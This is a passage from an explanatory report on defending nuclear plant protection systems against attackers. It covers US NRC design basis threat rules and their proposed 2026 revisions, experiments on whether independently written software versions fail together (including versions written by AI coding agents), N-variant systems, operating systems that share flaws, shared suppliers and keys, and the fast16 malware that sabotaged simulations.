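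Littlewood and Strigini say that extrapolating from statistics is "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments, and a capable state's attack on a nuclear plant would be one of these. In the 1993 paper, Littlewood and his co-authors recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study. So the researchers who argue for using probability do not claim to have usable attack rates for the plants that most need protection.

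An attacker's patience also matters. Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring security by the effort an attacker must spend, including money, skill and time, rather than by time alone. Suppose that breaking into a system takes ten person-years on average, and that each further month of work has the same chance of success. A team willing to spend 30 person-years would then succeed about 95 per cent of the time. The average is useful for judging casual attackers, who give up early, but offers little reassurance against a team that persists. Littlewood and colleagues leave open whether unlimited effort would make success certain or whether some systems would still hold out. For a plant, the question is whether an attacker could reach the backup with enough effort or could not reach it at all.

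Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an attacker could make 100 separate attempts without anyone noticing, and each had a 0.01 chance of defeating both channels, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. With a 0.0001 chance per attempt, it would be about 1 per cent.

These last figures compare two designs on the assumption that a particular attacker is present, so they do not depend on how often attacks happen. Littlewood and Strigini see such comparisons as the main strength of probabilistic methods, because a comparison can hold over a wide range of uncertain values. An owner who doesn't know whether an attack will come once a decade or never can still see that the design with separated weaknesses is better. Game models also calculate the attacker's best choice against each design.

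A patient, well-informed attacker can still exploit a condition missing from the list behind the calculation. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible attack in advance, even in principle, because attackers sometimes invent new ones. The 0.0001 in the table is the worst result among the conditions the owner thought to include, so a single omitted condition in which both channels are weak would make it wrong.

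## How nuclear rules separate accidents from attacks

Nobody can list every possible attack on a plant, but a regulator still has to tell owners what to defend against. US nuclear regulators do this with two sets of rules, which apply to the same pumps, breakers and computers. The safety rules cover accidents and leave attackers almost entirely to the security rules. The security rules cover attackers only up to the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker a nuclear site must be able to defeat.

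### What safety reviewers check

The 1971 requirement for diversity in protection systems is in General Design Criterion 22, which the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* quotes in full. Designers must make sure that natural phenomena, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents do not stop the protection system from working, but the criterion does not list attacks.

Engineers still separated accidents from attacks when digital controls arrived. In *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on engineering against cyber attack, Chuck Forshee of Idaho National Laboratory recalls installing such controls at a test reactor in the early 1990s. His team had to answer safety questions about faults and failures, and "did not consider sabotage". He adds that safety analysts still resist requests to work through everything a hacker might try.

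Regulatory Guide 1.152, the NRC's guidance on programmable devices in safety systems, keeps to the same boundary. If an owner adds a security feature to a safety system, the NRC's safety reviewers check only that the feature does not make the system less reliable or stop it from doing its job. For example, if an owner filtered the data entering each division of the protection system, the reviewers would check whether a fault in the filter could delay a trip, but not whether the filter could keep out an intruder.

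Safety reviewers have good reason to check this, because a security feature can itself become a common cause of failure. If all four divisions use the same filter, it could block all four. Under the safety guidance, owners who consider security features should also make sure that the safety system has no electronic path for unauthorised access, and the NRC would accept a one-way link for this purpose. But in the diversity assessment, reviewers still assume that the failure comes from a latent design defect. The branch technical position assigns the work to specialists in instrumentation, reactor systems, human factors and risk, but not security.

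The division also affects which accidents the plant has to survive. Clark and Rowland (2021), in *Safety and Security Defense-in-Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, note that engineers chose the design-basis events for existing US reactors, except newer designs such as the AP1000, without security in mind. An attacker might cause one of those events, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. They might also start every emergency cooling function at once, which the risk models do not consider, or change the order in which the plant's systems respond. A backup that copes with every event in the safety report may therefore not cope with everything an attacker could cause.

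### What security reviewers check

The main rule on cyber attack is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), which dates from a broad revision of the security rules in March 2009. It requires plant owners to protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. Owners can choose how to meet this requirement, and most of the detail is in guidance. They can follow the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or an industry equivalent, and the NRC inspects what they do.

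Under Regulatory Guide 5.71, an owner identifies the digital equipment that matters and applies a list of security controls to it. The NRC updated the guide after 13 years, and Utility Dive reported that the new version clarified the advice on defence in depth. Clark and Rowland of Sandia National Laboratories had called the earlier guidance adequate but too conservative. Owners did not sort equipment by how much it contributed to safety, so they could spend much effort on devices that hardly affected risk. Plants also relied heavily on isolated networks and locked doors, which do little to reveal an intruder already inside.

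Isolation has worked at least once. In 2019, intruders got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant, but the separate network that runs the reactors was unaffected, according to NDTV. The malware was designed for spying, so the incident is weak evidence of how well isolation would protect a plant from someone trying to damage it.

Clark and Rowland write that an owner can deal with a cyber attack either by designing the plant to stay safe even if the attack succeeds or by trying to prevent the attack from succeeding. The NRC's diversity assessment applies the first approach to design defects, while cybersecurity programmes mostly rely on the second.

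The security rules do consider equipment in combination. Owners have to identify target sets, which are groups of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat together to cause serious damage. They have to consider cyber attacks when identifying these sets. A diverse backup makes a target set larger, because attackers have to defeat the backup too. As with the internet's root servers, though, a larger set adds little work for an intruder who can reach everything in it the same way.

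### When safety and security conflict

Some measures improve safety but weaken security, or the reverse. A connection that lets a manufacturer diagnose equipment remotely improves safety because the manufacturer may notice a failing pump early, but an intruder could use the same connection. A control-room display that locks after several wrong passwords slows down an intruder, but it could also shut out an operator who mistypes in an emergency.

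Another section of the 2009 rules, 10 CFR 73.58, requires owners to look for such conflicts before they change the plant or its security arrangements. If they find one, they must tell the people concerned and take steps to maintain both safety and security. This duty is useful, but it applies only to changes, so a weakness that the main system and the backup have shared since the plant opened would not trigger it.

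International bodies have similar guidance. The safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call for designers to integrate safety and security so that neither compromises the other. The agency published guidance on managing the two together at power plants in 2010 and on computer security for instrumentation and control systems in 2018. IEC 62859, a 2016 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how to coordinate safety and cybersecurity in those systems. Its aims include avoiding conflicts between the two and finding measures that serve both. Diversity might be one such measure, but the standard does not establish how much a diverse backup protects against an attacker.

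### The attacker described in the rules

The design basis threat has been in the NRC's rules since 1979. It covers both sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, but power reactors mainly have to defend against sabotage. The current list is in 10 CFR 73.1, which the government publishes online as the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*. For sabotage, it has five parts:

1. an assault, a stealthy attack or a deception by one or more groups, or by individuals, through one or more entry points
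2. an internal threat
3. a vehicle bomb on land
4. a vehicle bomb on water
5. a cyber attack.

The rules describe the assault in the most detail. The attackers have military training and skills, are willing to kill or die, and know enough about the plant to find the equipment they need to destroy. They may carry automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and arrive by land or water. An insider may also help them actively, for example by disabling alarms or joining the attack, or passively, for example by supplying information.

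The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are secret, and only people with clearance and a need to know can read the NRC documents that specify them. Regulatory Guide 5.69, which explains how to apply the sabotage threat, is not public either. The NRC can revise the secret details without changing the rule, as long as they still fit the published description.

Much of that description dates from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2003, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. In 2005, Congress told it to revise the rule and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large explosives and help from several employees. The resulting rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), added boats, waterborne bombs and attacks by several groups at once. It also replaced vague phrases such as "several persons" with the modes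 of attack now in the list.

Insiders were already part of the design basis threat, but the old text referred to inside help from an "individual". The NRC removed that word so that it could assume more than one insider. One commenter wanted police officers and National Guard members to be included as insiders, but the NRC declined because they are not part of the plant's workforce. It would count any of them who turned against the plant as an external attacker.

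The 2005 draft of the design basis threat rule did not explicitly list cyber attack. The NRC added it to the final rule after a commenter asked for an independent assessment of the plants' computers and for the results to go into the design basis threat. Bob Anderson and Joseph Price of Idaho National Laboratory, quoted in *Restoring Trust*, say the design basis threat historically did not address cybersecurity at all. They recommend that engineers also consider blended attacks, which combine computer intrusion with a physical assault.

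The published entry is still only "A cyber attack". It doesn't specify the attacker's skills, resources or preparation time, although the secret documents may. The entries for the two vehicle bombs include the phrase "may be coordinated with an external assault", but the cyber attack entry doesn't. An outsider therefore can't tell from the rule whether a plant must be ready for someone who spends two years inside its networks and then disables the protection system during an armed assault.

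### Enemy states

Another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts plant owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted it in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. Its main purpose was to clarify that private companies did not have to defend against attacks that typically only foreign armed forces could carry out.

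The design basis threat, by contrast, describes what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them. An attack can therefore exceed it without coming from an enemy state, and the NRC can assume a more capable attacker without necessarily conflicting with the 1967 rule.

The two limits have much the same effect for physical attacks, because states have missiles and bombers and other attackers generally don't. They are harder to reconcile for cyber attacks, because a state's malicious code may enter a plant by the same route as a criminal's, and the owner may never find out who wrote it. A limit based on capability makes more sense here than one based on identity. Yet when the NRC proposed in 2026 to relax its rules on handling sensitive security information, one reason it gave was that the design basis threat focuses on "threats posed by non-state actors". It is not public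 how much of a hostile government's hacking ability an owner must be able to defeat.

### Whether to limit the assumed attacker

The NRC's case for a limit is mainly practical. It argues that people can imagine endless kinds of attack, so its staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. To set the size of the assault force, they analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks and consulted police and intelligence agencies. An owner who knows the assumed attacker can decide how many guards to hire and where to put barriers. The NRC can then test these defences in force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach the plant's vital equipment. Without a limit, owners could not tell when their defences were sufficient, and inspectors would have nothing definite to check.

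A limit also divides responsibility between companies and the government. Private guards cannot legally use many military weapons, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to defeat an attacker whom only those weapons could stop. If an attack exceeds the limit, the NRC still expects the guards to respond, though less effectively, and expects outside forces to help.

Critics objected to how the NRC chose the limit. The NRC assumes the largest attacker that "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against, so the limit depends on the guards' strength as well as the attacker's. Some commenters suspected that the limit was really based on cost. The NRC replied that it may not legally consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, and that it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards. This answers the accusation about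 cost, but attackers still have no reason to limit themselves to what private guards can handle.

Secrecy makes the limit hard to check. Several commenters wanted plants to defend against at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC disagreed but could not say what number it had chosen. It did show the draft details to the nuclear industry's trade association and two states, which had clearance and a need to know. There are good reasons to keep the number secret, but the public has to take the NRC's word that it is high enough.

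The argument for a limit is weaker for cyber attacks than for armed assaults. An assault can be measured by the number of attackers and the power of their weapons, which both change fairly slowly. Cyber attacks have no comparable measure, since one person who knows of a flaw that the defenders don't may do more than a hundred people without that knowledge. Studying past tactics also works poorly against new methods.

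The NRC took another approach to aircraft attacks, which it left out of the design basis threat. About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule called for barriers against aircraft, such as a frame of steel beams and cables around the reactor. The NRC rejected the idea and relied on the armed forces and aviation authorities to stop a hijacked plane. But in February 2002 it had already ordered owners to work out how they would cool the reactor core, the containment building and the spent fuel if they lost large areas of the plant to fire or explosion.

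Such a requirement starts from the failure itself, as the diversity assessment does, so it applies regardless of who started the fire or how. Backups could be judged the same way against attackers whom nobody can describe in advance. The owner would assume that an attacker has taken over the main system and everything connected to it, and show that the plant can still reach a safe state. This would still need detailed standards. When the NRC inspected the plants' plans for fires and explosions in 2002 and 2003, it found such large differences between them that it had to write further guidance, and it inspected every plant again in 2005.

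### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. The NRC proposed the security changes on 23 June 2026 in *Modernizing Security Requirements* and took comments until 27 July. The changes had apparently not become final by October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called a different rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

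The proposal would delete 10 CFR 73.58 and add a shorter requirement to the main physical security rule. Owners would still have to manage changes that could harm safety or security, but the details would move into guidance. The proposal would also change the required level of protection against cyber attack in 10 CFR 73.54 from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance". The NRC decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice, so this may change little. New plants could choose a different cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which bases the required protection on the consequences of an attack. The NRC wrote that rule for its new licensing framework for advanced reactors, which it finalised in March 2026.

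The NRC also wants to cut about 19 per cent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 and concentrate on those that matter for safety and security. This partly addresses Clark and Rowland's complaint about wasted effort, but whether it weakens protection depends on which controls the NRC removes. The NRC would also drop the separate procedure for reporting cyber incidents. No plant has ever used it. Owners have reported through the general safety and security procedures instead, so the lack of use is not evidence that no incidents have happened.

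A larger change concerns target sets, the combinations of equipment whose defeat would lead to a serious release. An owner could assess whether the attacker in the design basis threat could defeat any target set if guards and operators did nothing to stop it. If not, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rule, though 10 CFR 73.54 would still apply. This would reward designs that are hard to sabotage, but it would also make it more important to define the attacker accurately. An owner who assumed too weak an attacker could end up with a vulnerable design and fewer guards.

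Among other changes, the NRC's proposed security rules would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor site and require each guard to take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is simply to save reactor owners money and that the changes would make plants more vulnerable. The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past, which could be true even if the Union's description is also accurate.

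One proposed change would require applicants for new reactors to consider both safety and security during design and, where possible, solve security problems through the design itself. The framework for advanced reactors already requires this. The change would give designers a reason to check whether an intruder could reach the protection system and its backup by the same route.

The NRC's division between safety and security work has changed less. Eight days after the security proposal, the NRC published a separate package on reactor licensing and safety, *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026). In November, it issued a rule limiting the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of independent safety experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the notice describes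 threat assessment, physical security and force-on-force exercises as outside the committee's reviews because the NRC considers them unrelated or only tangential to plant safety. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

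## Whether different software in each channel stops an attacker

Nuclear regulators accept different software in the main system and the backup as a defence against accidental errors. In a related technique, N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. Both arrangements work well only if the programs tend to fail on different inputs. Experiments show that this is hard to achieve even for accidental errors. An attacker can also search for inputs on which all the programs fail, or attack each program separately.

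### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

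Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 cases of two or more versions failing together, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Some pairs were much worse than the total suggests. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one California version failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. A plant that used one in its main system and the other in its backup would have been no safer than with the Virginia version alone.

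Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared mistakes, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether versions fail independently. They had never claimed that the technique was useless, and had warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly see clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much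 more.

Testing cannot easily show whether software channels in a nuclear plant fail independently. The software in the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Two independent channels of that quality would fail together once in 100 million demands. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to run about 300 million realistic tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

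### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains such results by supposing that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. If two teams come from the same pool, the covariance that measures how far their programs fail on the same inputs becomes the variance of θ:

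P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is positive unless every input is equally hard. When it is positive, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that half of all teams get it wrong, and that every team gets all the other inputs right. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000 on average. If the programs failed independently, two of them would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually fail together on one in 4,000.

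Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs can be zero or negative. Suppose that, in the example, a second method makes the hard input easy but a different, equally rare input hard. Two programs written by different methods would then never fail together. Forcing teams to work differently can therefore help, but only if it changes which inputs they find hard. Having one team use a different programming language, for example, may not stop both teams from making the same mistake in geometry.

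### Versions written by AI

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help, make extra versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-input trial.

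More than half of the 48 versions never failed. Even so, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if versions failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Versions from different agent systems also often failed together.

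The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Some other failures happened because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of inputs that caused a failure from about 387 for a single version to about 131 for a majority vote among three. About 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, and an attacker might find such inputs by having the same agents write more versions and studying their mistakes.

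The experiment used only one specification, and Ron and colleagues note that the models share training data. The experiment also counted wrong answers rather than security flaws, so it does not show whether AI-written versions tend to share weaknesses that would let an intruder take control.

### Variants that one attack cannot defeat together

Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *N-Variant Systems*, take a more deliberate approach. They choose a type of attack and build two variants of a program so that no single attack of that type can work on both. This is tailored diversity, whereas N-version programming relies on separate teams happening to make different mistakes. One of their designs works as follows:

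1. A tool makes two variants of the same program. They do the same job, but every memory address begins with 0 in the first variant and with 1 in the second.
2. When an input arrives, the system sends a copy to both variants.
3. Suppose the input is an attack that makes the program use a memory address chosen by the attacker. An address beginning with 0 may work in the first variant but is invalid in the second, and the reverse is true of an address beginning with 1.
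4. The variant that receives an invalid address crashes.
5. A monitor compares the requests that the variants make to the operating system. If the requests don't match or one variant has crashed, the monitor raises an alarm before the other can change anything outside the program.

The defence can work even if the attacker knows all of this, whereas many others randomise a program's memory layout and stop working if the attacker discovers it.

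A second design protects against attackers who insert their own instructions into a running program. Every genuine instruction carries a tag that differs between the variants, so an inserted instruction can have the right tag for only one of them. The main drawback is the extra computing time, because the system runs everything twice. On a web server, the design with separate addresses slowed responses by about 18 per cent under a light load and roughly halved the server's capacity under a heavy one.

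### What the guarantee covers

The security argument depends on two properties. First, the variants must stay in matching states on normal inputs. Second, any attack of the chosen type that takes over one variant must put the other into a state that the monitor flags as wrong. If both hold, no attack of that type can succeed unnoticed.

For the two designs, this covers attacks that must supply a complete memory address and attacks that insert complete instructions, but not attacks that use relative positions in memory or misuse instructions already in the program. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data. Pucella and Schneider (2006), in *Independence from obfuscation*, observe that designers often list the attacks a particular change defeats but seldom examine how effective diversity is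 overall.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Cox and colleagues did not fully prove the first property for a real server and relied partly on informal arguments. Both variants depend on the same monitor and operating system, so a flaw in either of these shared parts could defeat the arrangement.

The guarantee does not cover errors in the shared specification. Suppose a specification lets a maintenance command raise the pressure at which a reactor trips, without a second person's approval. If an intruder sends that command, both variants accept it as valid input and respond identically, so the monitor detects no disagreement. Cox and colleagues suggest adding a separately designed program as a third variant. It might catch some logical errors that the first two share, but it would not catch this one if the team that wrote it had followed the same specification.

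When the monitor detects an attack, it stops the variants and restarts them. Cox and colleagues count this as a success because the attacker has only interrupted the service. Stopping the variants would suit a channel in which any interruption drops the control rods, but it could be dangerous in one that has to keep emergency cooling running.

### Flaws shared by operating systems

The main system and the backup usually run separately, with no monitor comparing every step, so an attacker can use a different method against each. If the two share a flaw, a single method can work against both. Researchers have used public records to estimate how often different operating systems (the basic software that runs other programs) share flaws.

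In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined 2,270 security flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database published for 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. They counted the flaws that each pair of systems shared in three setups: with all the bundled software, without applications, and without applications on a machine that attackers could reach only over a network.

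| Pair of systems | All software | No applications | No applications, network attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 120 | 85 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Systems from the same family share far more flaws because they reuse code. In the strictest setup, 18 of the 55 possible pairs shared no published flaw. Flaws common to larger groups were rare, with 43 affecting three systems and only seven affecting four or more. The most widespread flaw affected six systems and was in the software for TCP, a protocol computers use to exchange data. Operating systems often reuse this code, and even separately written versions have to follow the same protocol.

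These figures support choosing unrelated systems, but they have serious limits. The database includes only published flaws, and an attacker may know of others. It also doesn't establish that each flaw is exploitable, or that anyone checked every system on the list. Some entries may therefore overstate how much two systems share, while others omit affected systems. For example, the entry for the TCP flaw did not list Red Hat, although the company said the flaw affected some of its releases. Garcia and colleagues also cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 US security notices, in which 21 per cent of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That analysis included applications and other products as well as operating systems.

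Even if a count of zero shared flaws is accurate, a determined attacker could compromise both systems by using a different flaw in each. In the strictest setup, OpenBSD had 62 published flaws of its own and Debian had 28. Needing two flaws instead of one makes the attack more work and gives the defenders more time to fix the first.

### Why channels need renewing

Intrusion-tolerant systems are groups of computers designed to keep working correctly while an attacker controls some of them. A common design uses four computers and keeps working if an attacker controls one. But if the computers never change, an attacker can take over one, stay hidden there and try to take over the next.

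Suppose an attacker works on two different channels in turn and needs 60 days to find a usable flaw in each. If nobody notices the first intrusion, the attacker controls both channels after 120 days. Periodic renewal, which restarts each channel from a clean copy, say every 30 days, doesn't prevent this because the clean copy still has the old flaw. The attacker loses the first channel at each restart, gets back in quickly by the same route, and still controls both after 120 days.

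Garcia, Bessani and Neves (2011), in *Diverse OS Rejuvenation for Intrusion Tolerance*, therefore propose also changing the software at each renewal, so that knowledge of the old flaws is less useful. In the example, the attacker would have only 30 days to do 60 days' work. This assumes that the attacker cannot prepare in advance, but someone with copies of all the versions could look for flaws in each one beforehand and wait for a vulnerable pair to come into use.

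The supply of different systems is also limited. Under the common design, tolerating four compromised computers requires 13 different operating systems, and the 2013 study examined only 11. Garcia and colleagues describe a method by Roeder and Schneider that automatically generates a new variant of a program at each restart, for example by rearranging its memory. This can supply many variants, but it doesn't change the operating system or remove errors in the program's logic.

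*n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) warns that if an intruder has altered stored files, a clean copy of the software that reads them after a restart may be compromised again as soon as it starts. In a plant, those files might include the limits at which a channel trips.

Changing the software frequently would be difficult in a nuclear protection system, because each version would need its own testing and approval. Reloading the same approved program is more practical, and it would remove an intruder who had altered only the running copy. But reloading also creates a new dependency, because anyone who tampered with the stored copies could affect every channel that restarts from them.

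## Suppliers, tools and maintenance crews shared by different channels

Two differently designed channels can share more than a stored copy of a program. The main protection system and the backup may come from separate companies that buy chips from the same manufacturer. Their engineers may use the same compiler (the program that translates code into processor instructions) or the same design software, perhaps with the same AI model built in. At the plant, one contractor may maintain both systems with the same test instruments. A diagram of how the channels shut down the reactor would not show these links.

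### Why an attacker values a shared tool

Technicians calibrate a pressure sensor by comparing it with a reference gauge. The Westinghouse trip has four sensors and should happen at 2,385 pounds per square inch. If technicians calibrate all four with a gauge that reads 50 pounds too low, each sensor will show 2,385 only when the real pressure is 2,435. The backup's sensors will have the same error if the technicians use the same gauge on them, even if a different company made them. Checking the work with that gauge would not reveal the problem.

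An accidental error of this kind is often harmless, because most errors are small and the gauge might just as easily read too high, which would make the reactor trip early. Someone who tampers with the gauge can choose the direction and size of the error. Similarly, an accidental compiler bug tends to cause crashes or odd results that testers notice and is very unlikely to disable only the trip signal, but an attacker who can alter the compiler can aim for exactly that. A shared tool's record of accidental faults is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be to an attacker.

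### Separate keys for each channel

*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) calculates how much an attacker gains from what channels share. In the paper's example, three sensors report an electric motor's position to a controller over three cables. A voter accepts a reading if at least two of the three agree. The system encrypts every message, so an attacker with access to the cables needs a channel's key to read its messages or forge new ones. The attacker needs two keys to forge a majority if each channel has its own, but only one if the channels share a key.

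The keys are built into the hardware and stay the same for years, so attackers can record a few messages and take their time searching for the key. Good encryption would make the search hopeless, but Gashi and colleagues suppose that a flaw, such as a predictable way of choosing keys, leaves only T possible keys. An attacker who tries t of them finds a given key with probability τ = t/T. If all three channels share one key, τ is also the probability of controlling the vote.

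If the keys differ, the attacker does best to search for one channel's key until it turns up, then spend the remaining effort on a second channel. Each search takes a random share of T, anywhere between none and all of it. The chance that two such shares add up to no more than τ is about:

τ²/2

An attacker who can try a fifth of the possible keys has a 20 per cent chance against a shared key but only a 2 per cent chance against separate ones.

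By the same formula, an attacker who wants to succeed with probability p must search a share p of the possibilities if the channels share a key and √(2p) if their keys differ, which is √(2/p) times as much. Separate keys therefore require just over three times the work for a 20 per cent chance of success, and about ten times for a 2 per cent chance. This advantage shrinks as the attacker becomes able to search more possibilities, and falls to only twice the work for one who can search every possibility for both channels.

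Separate keys do not reduce confidentiality here, because the chance of finding at least one key is still τ. The calculation assumes that finding one key does not help an attacker find the next. If a vendor chose all three keys by the same predictable rule, an attacker who found the first might be able to work out the others.

### Compromised suppliers

Different keys give little protection if the encryption equipment has a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about. The designer might therefore buy the equipment from several suppliers. Suppose a fraction q of the suppliers in a large market are compromised, and the designer cannot tell which ones and chooses among suppliers at random.

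With one supplier for all three channels, the attacker controls the vote with probability q. Two suppliers bring no improvement, because one of them has to supply two channels, and the attacker controls the vote if that supplier is compromised. With three suppliers, at least two must be compromised, which has a probability of:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

| Fraction of suppliers compromised (q) | Attacker controls the vote, one or two suppliers | Attacker controls the vote, three suppliers | Attacker can read at least one channel, three suppliers |
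|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Above q = 0.5, using three suppliers makes matters worse, because most of the available suppliers are bad. Three suppliers help more when the market is small and only one company in it is compromised, because the attacker can then never get a majority.

The last column shows the risk to confidentiality. One compromised supplier is enough to expose the sensor readings, so every extra supplier is another possible source of a leak. At q = 0.2, going from one supplier to three cuts the chance of a forged majority by 0.096 but raises the chance of a leak by 0.288. On these figures, three suppliers are better than one if a forged majority would do more than three times as much harm as a leak. This is easily true when forged commands could cause an accident, although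 Gashi and colleagues point out that leaked readings could also help someone plan a better attack.

The finding that using two suppliers doesn't help depends on the voting rule, which sets how many systems it takes to shut down the reactor. If either the main system or the backup can do it alone, an attacker has to compromise both to prevent a shutdown. If each supplier has a probability q of being compromised, buying the systems from two suppliers instead of one would cut the risk of a blocked shutdown from q to about q², or from 0.2 to 0.04.

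These formulas assume that each supplier is compromised independently, which would not hold if the suppliers shared a chip maker. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised by itself, and their shared chip maker has a 5 per cent chance. Going from one supplier to three would then reduce the risk only from about 6.9 to 5.1 per cent. This is the beta-factor problem again, with the chip maker as the shared cause.

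An attacker can also find out which companies supply a particular plant and concentrate on them, so q may be higher for that plant's suppliers than for the industry as a whole. Gashi and colleagues take q as given, so the model is more useful for choosing between designs than for estimating how safe any of them is.

### Sabotaged calculations

Engineers also share the software they use for calculations, and attackers have exploited this. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, malware from around 2005 that its researchers said was meant to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of its targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, programs that simulate events such as crashes and explosions. The malware tampered with simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, as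 in a nuclear weapon. The physicist David Albright says in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the evidence points to Iran's weapons programme as the target.

Repeating a calculation on another computer would not have exposed the error, because fast16 spread through the internal network and the second computer would have given the same false answer. Changing versions was not safe either. The attackers covered up to ten builds of the software, and they added support for an older one after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have gone back to the older version when they saw strange results, and that the attackers then targeted that too. Even switching between LS-DYNA and AUTODYN might have failed, since fast16 could alter both. Ansys now owns both programs, so a plant that chose them for their different origins would have lost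 part of that difference through a business deal.

It is unclear how much damage fast16 did. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says the engineers saw no sign of anything wrong, but Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports SentinelOne's warning that small, systematic errors could degrade engineered systems or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright highly doubts that the faulty results reached real equipment. He expects the engineers saw their designs fail in simulation and wasted time trying to fix them.

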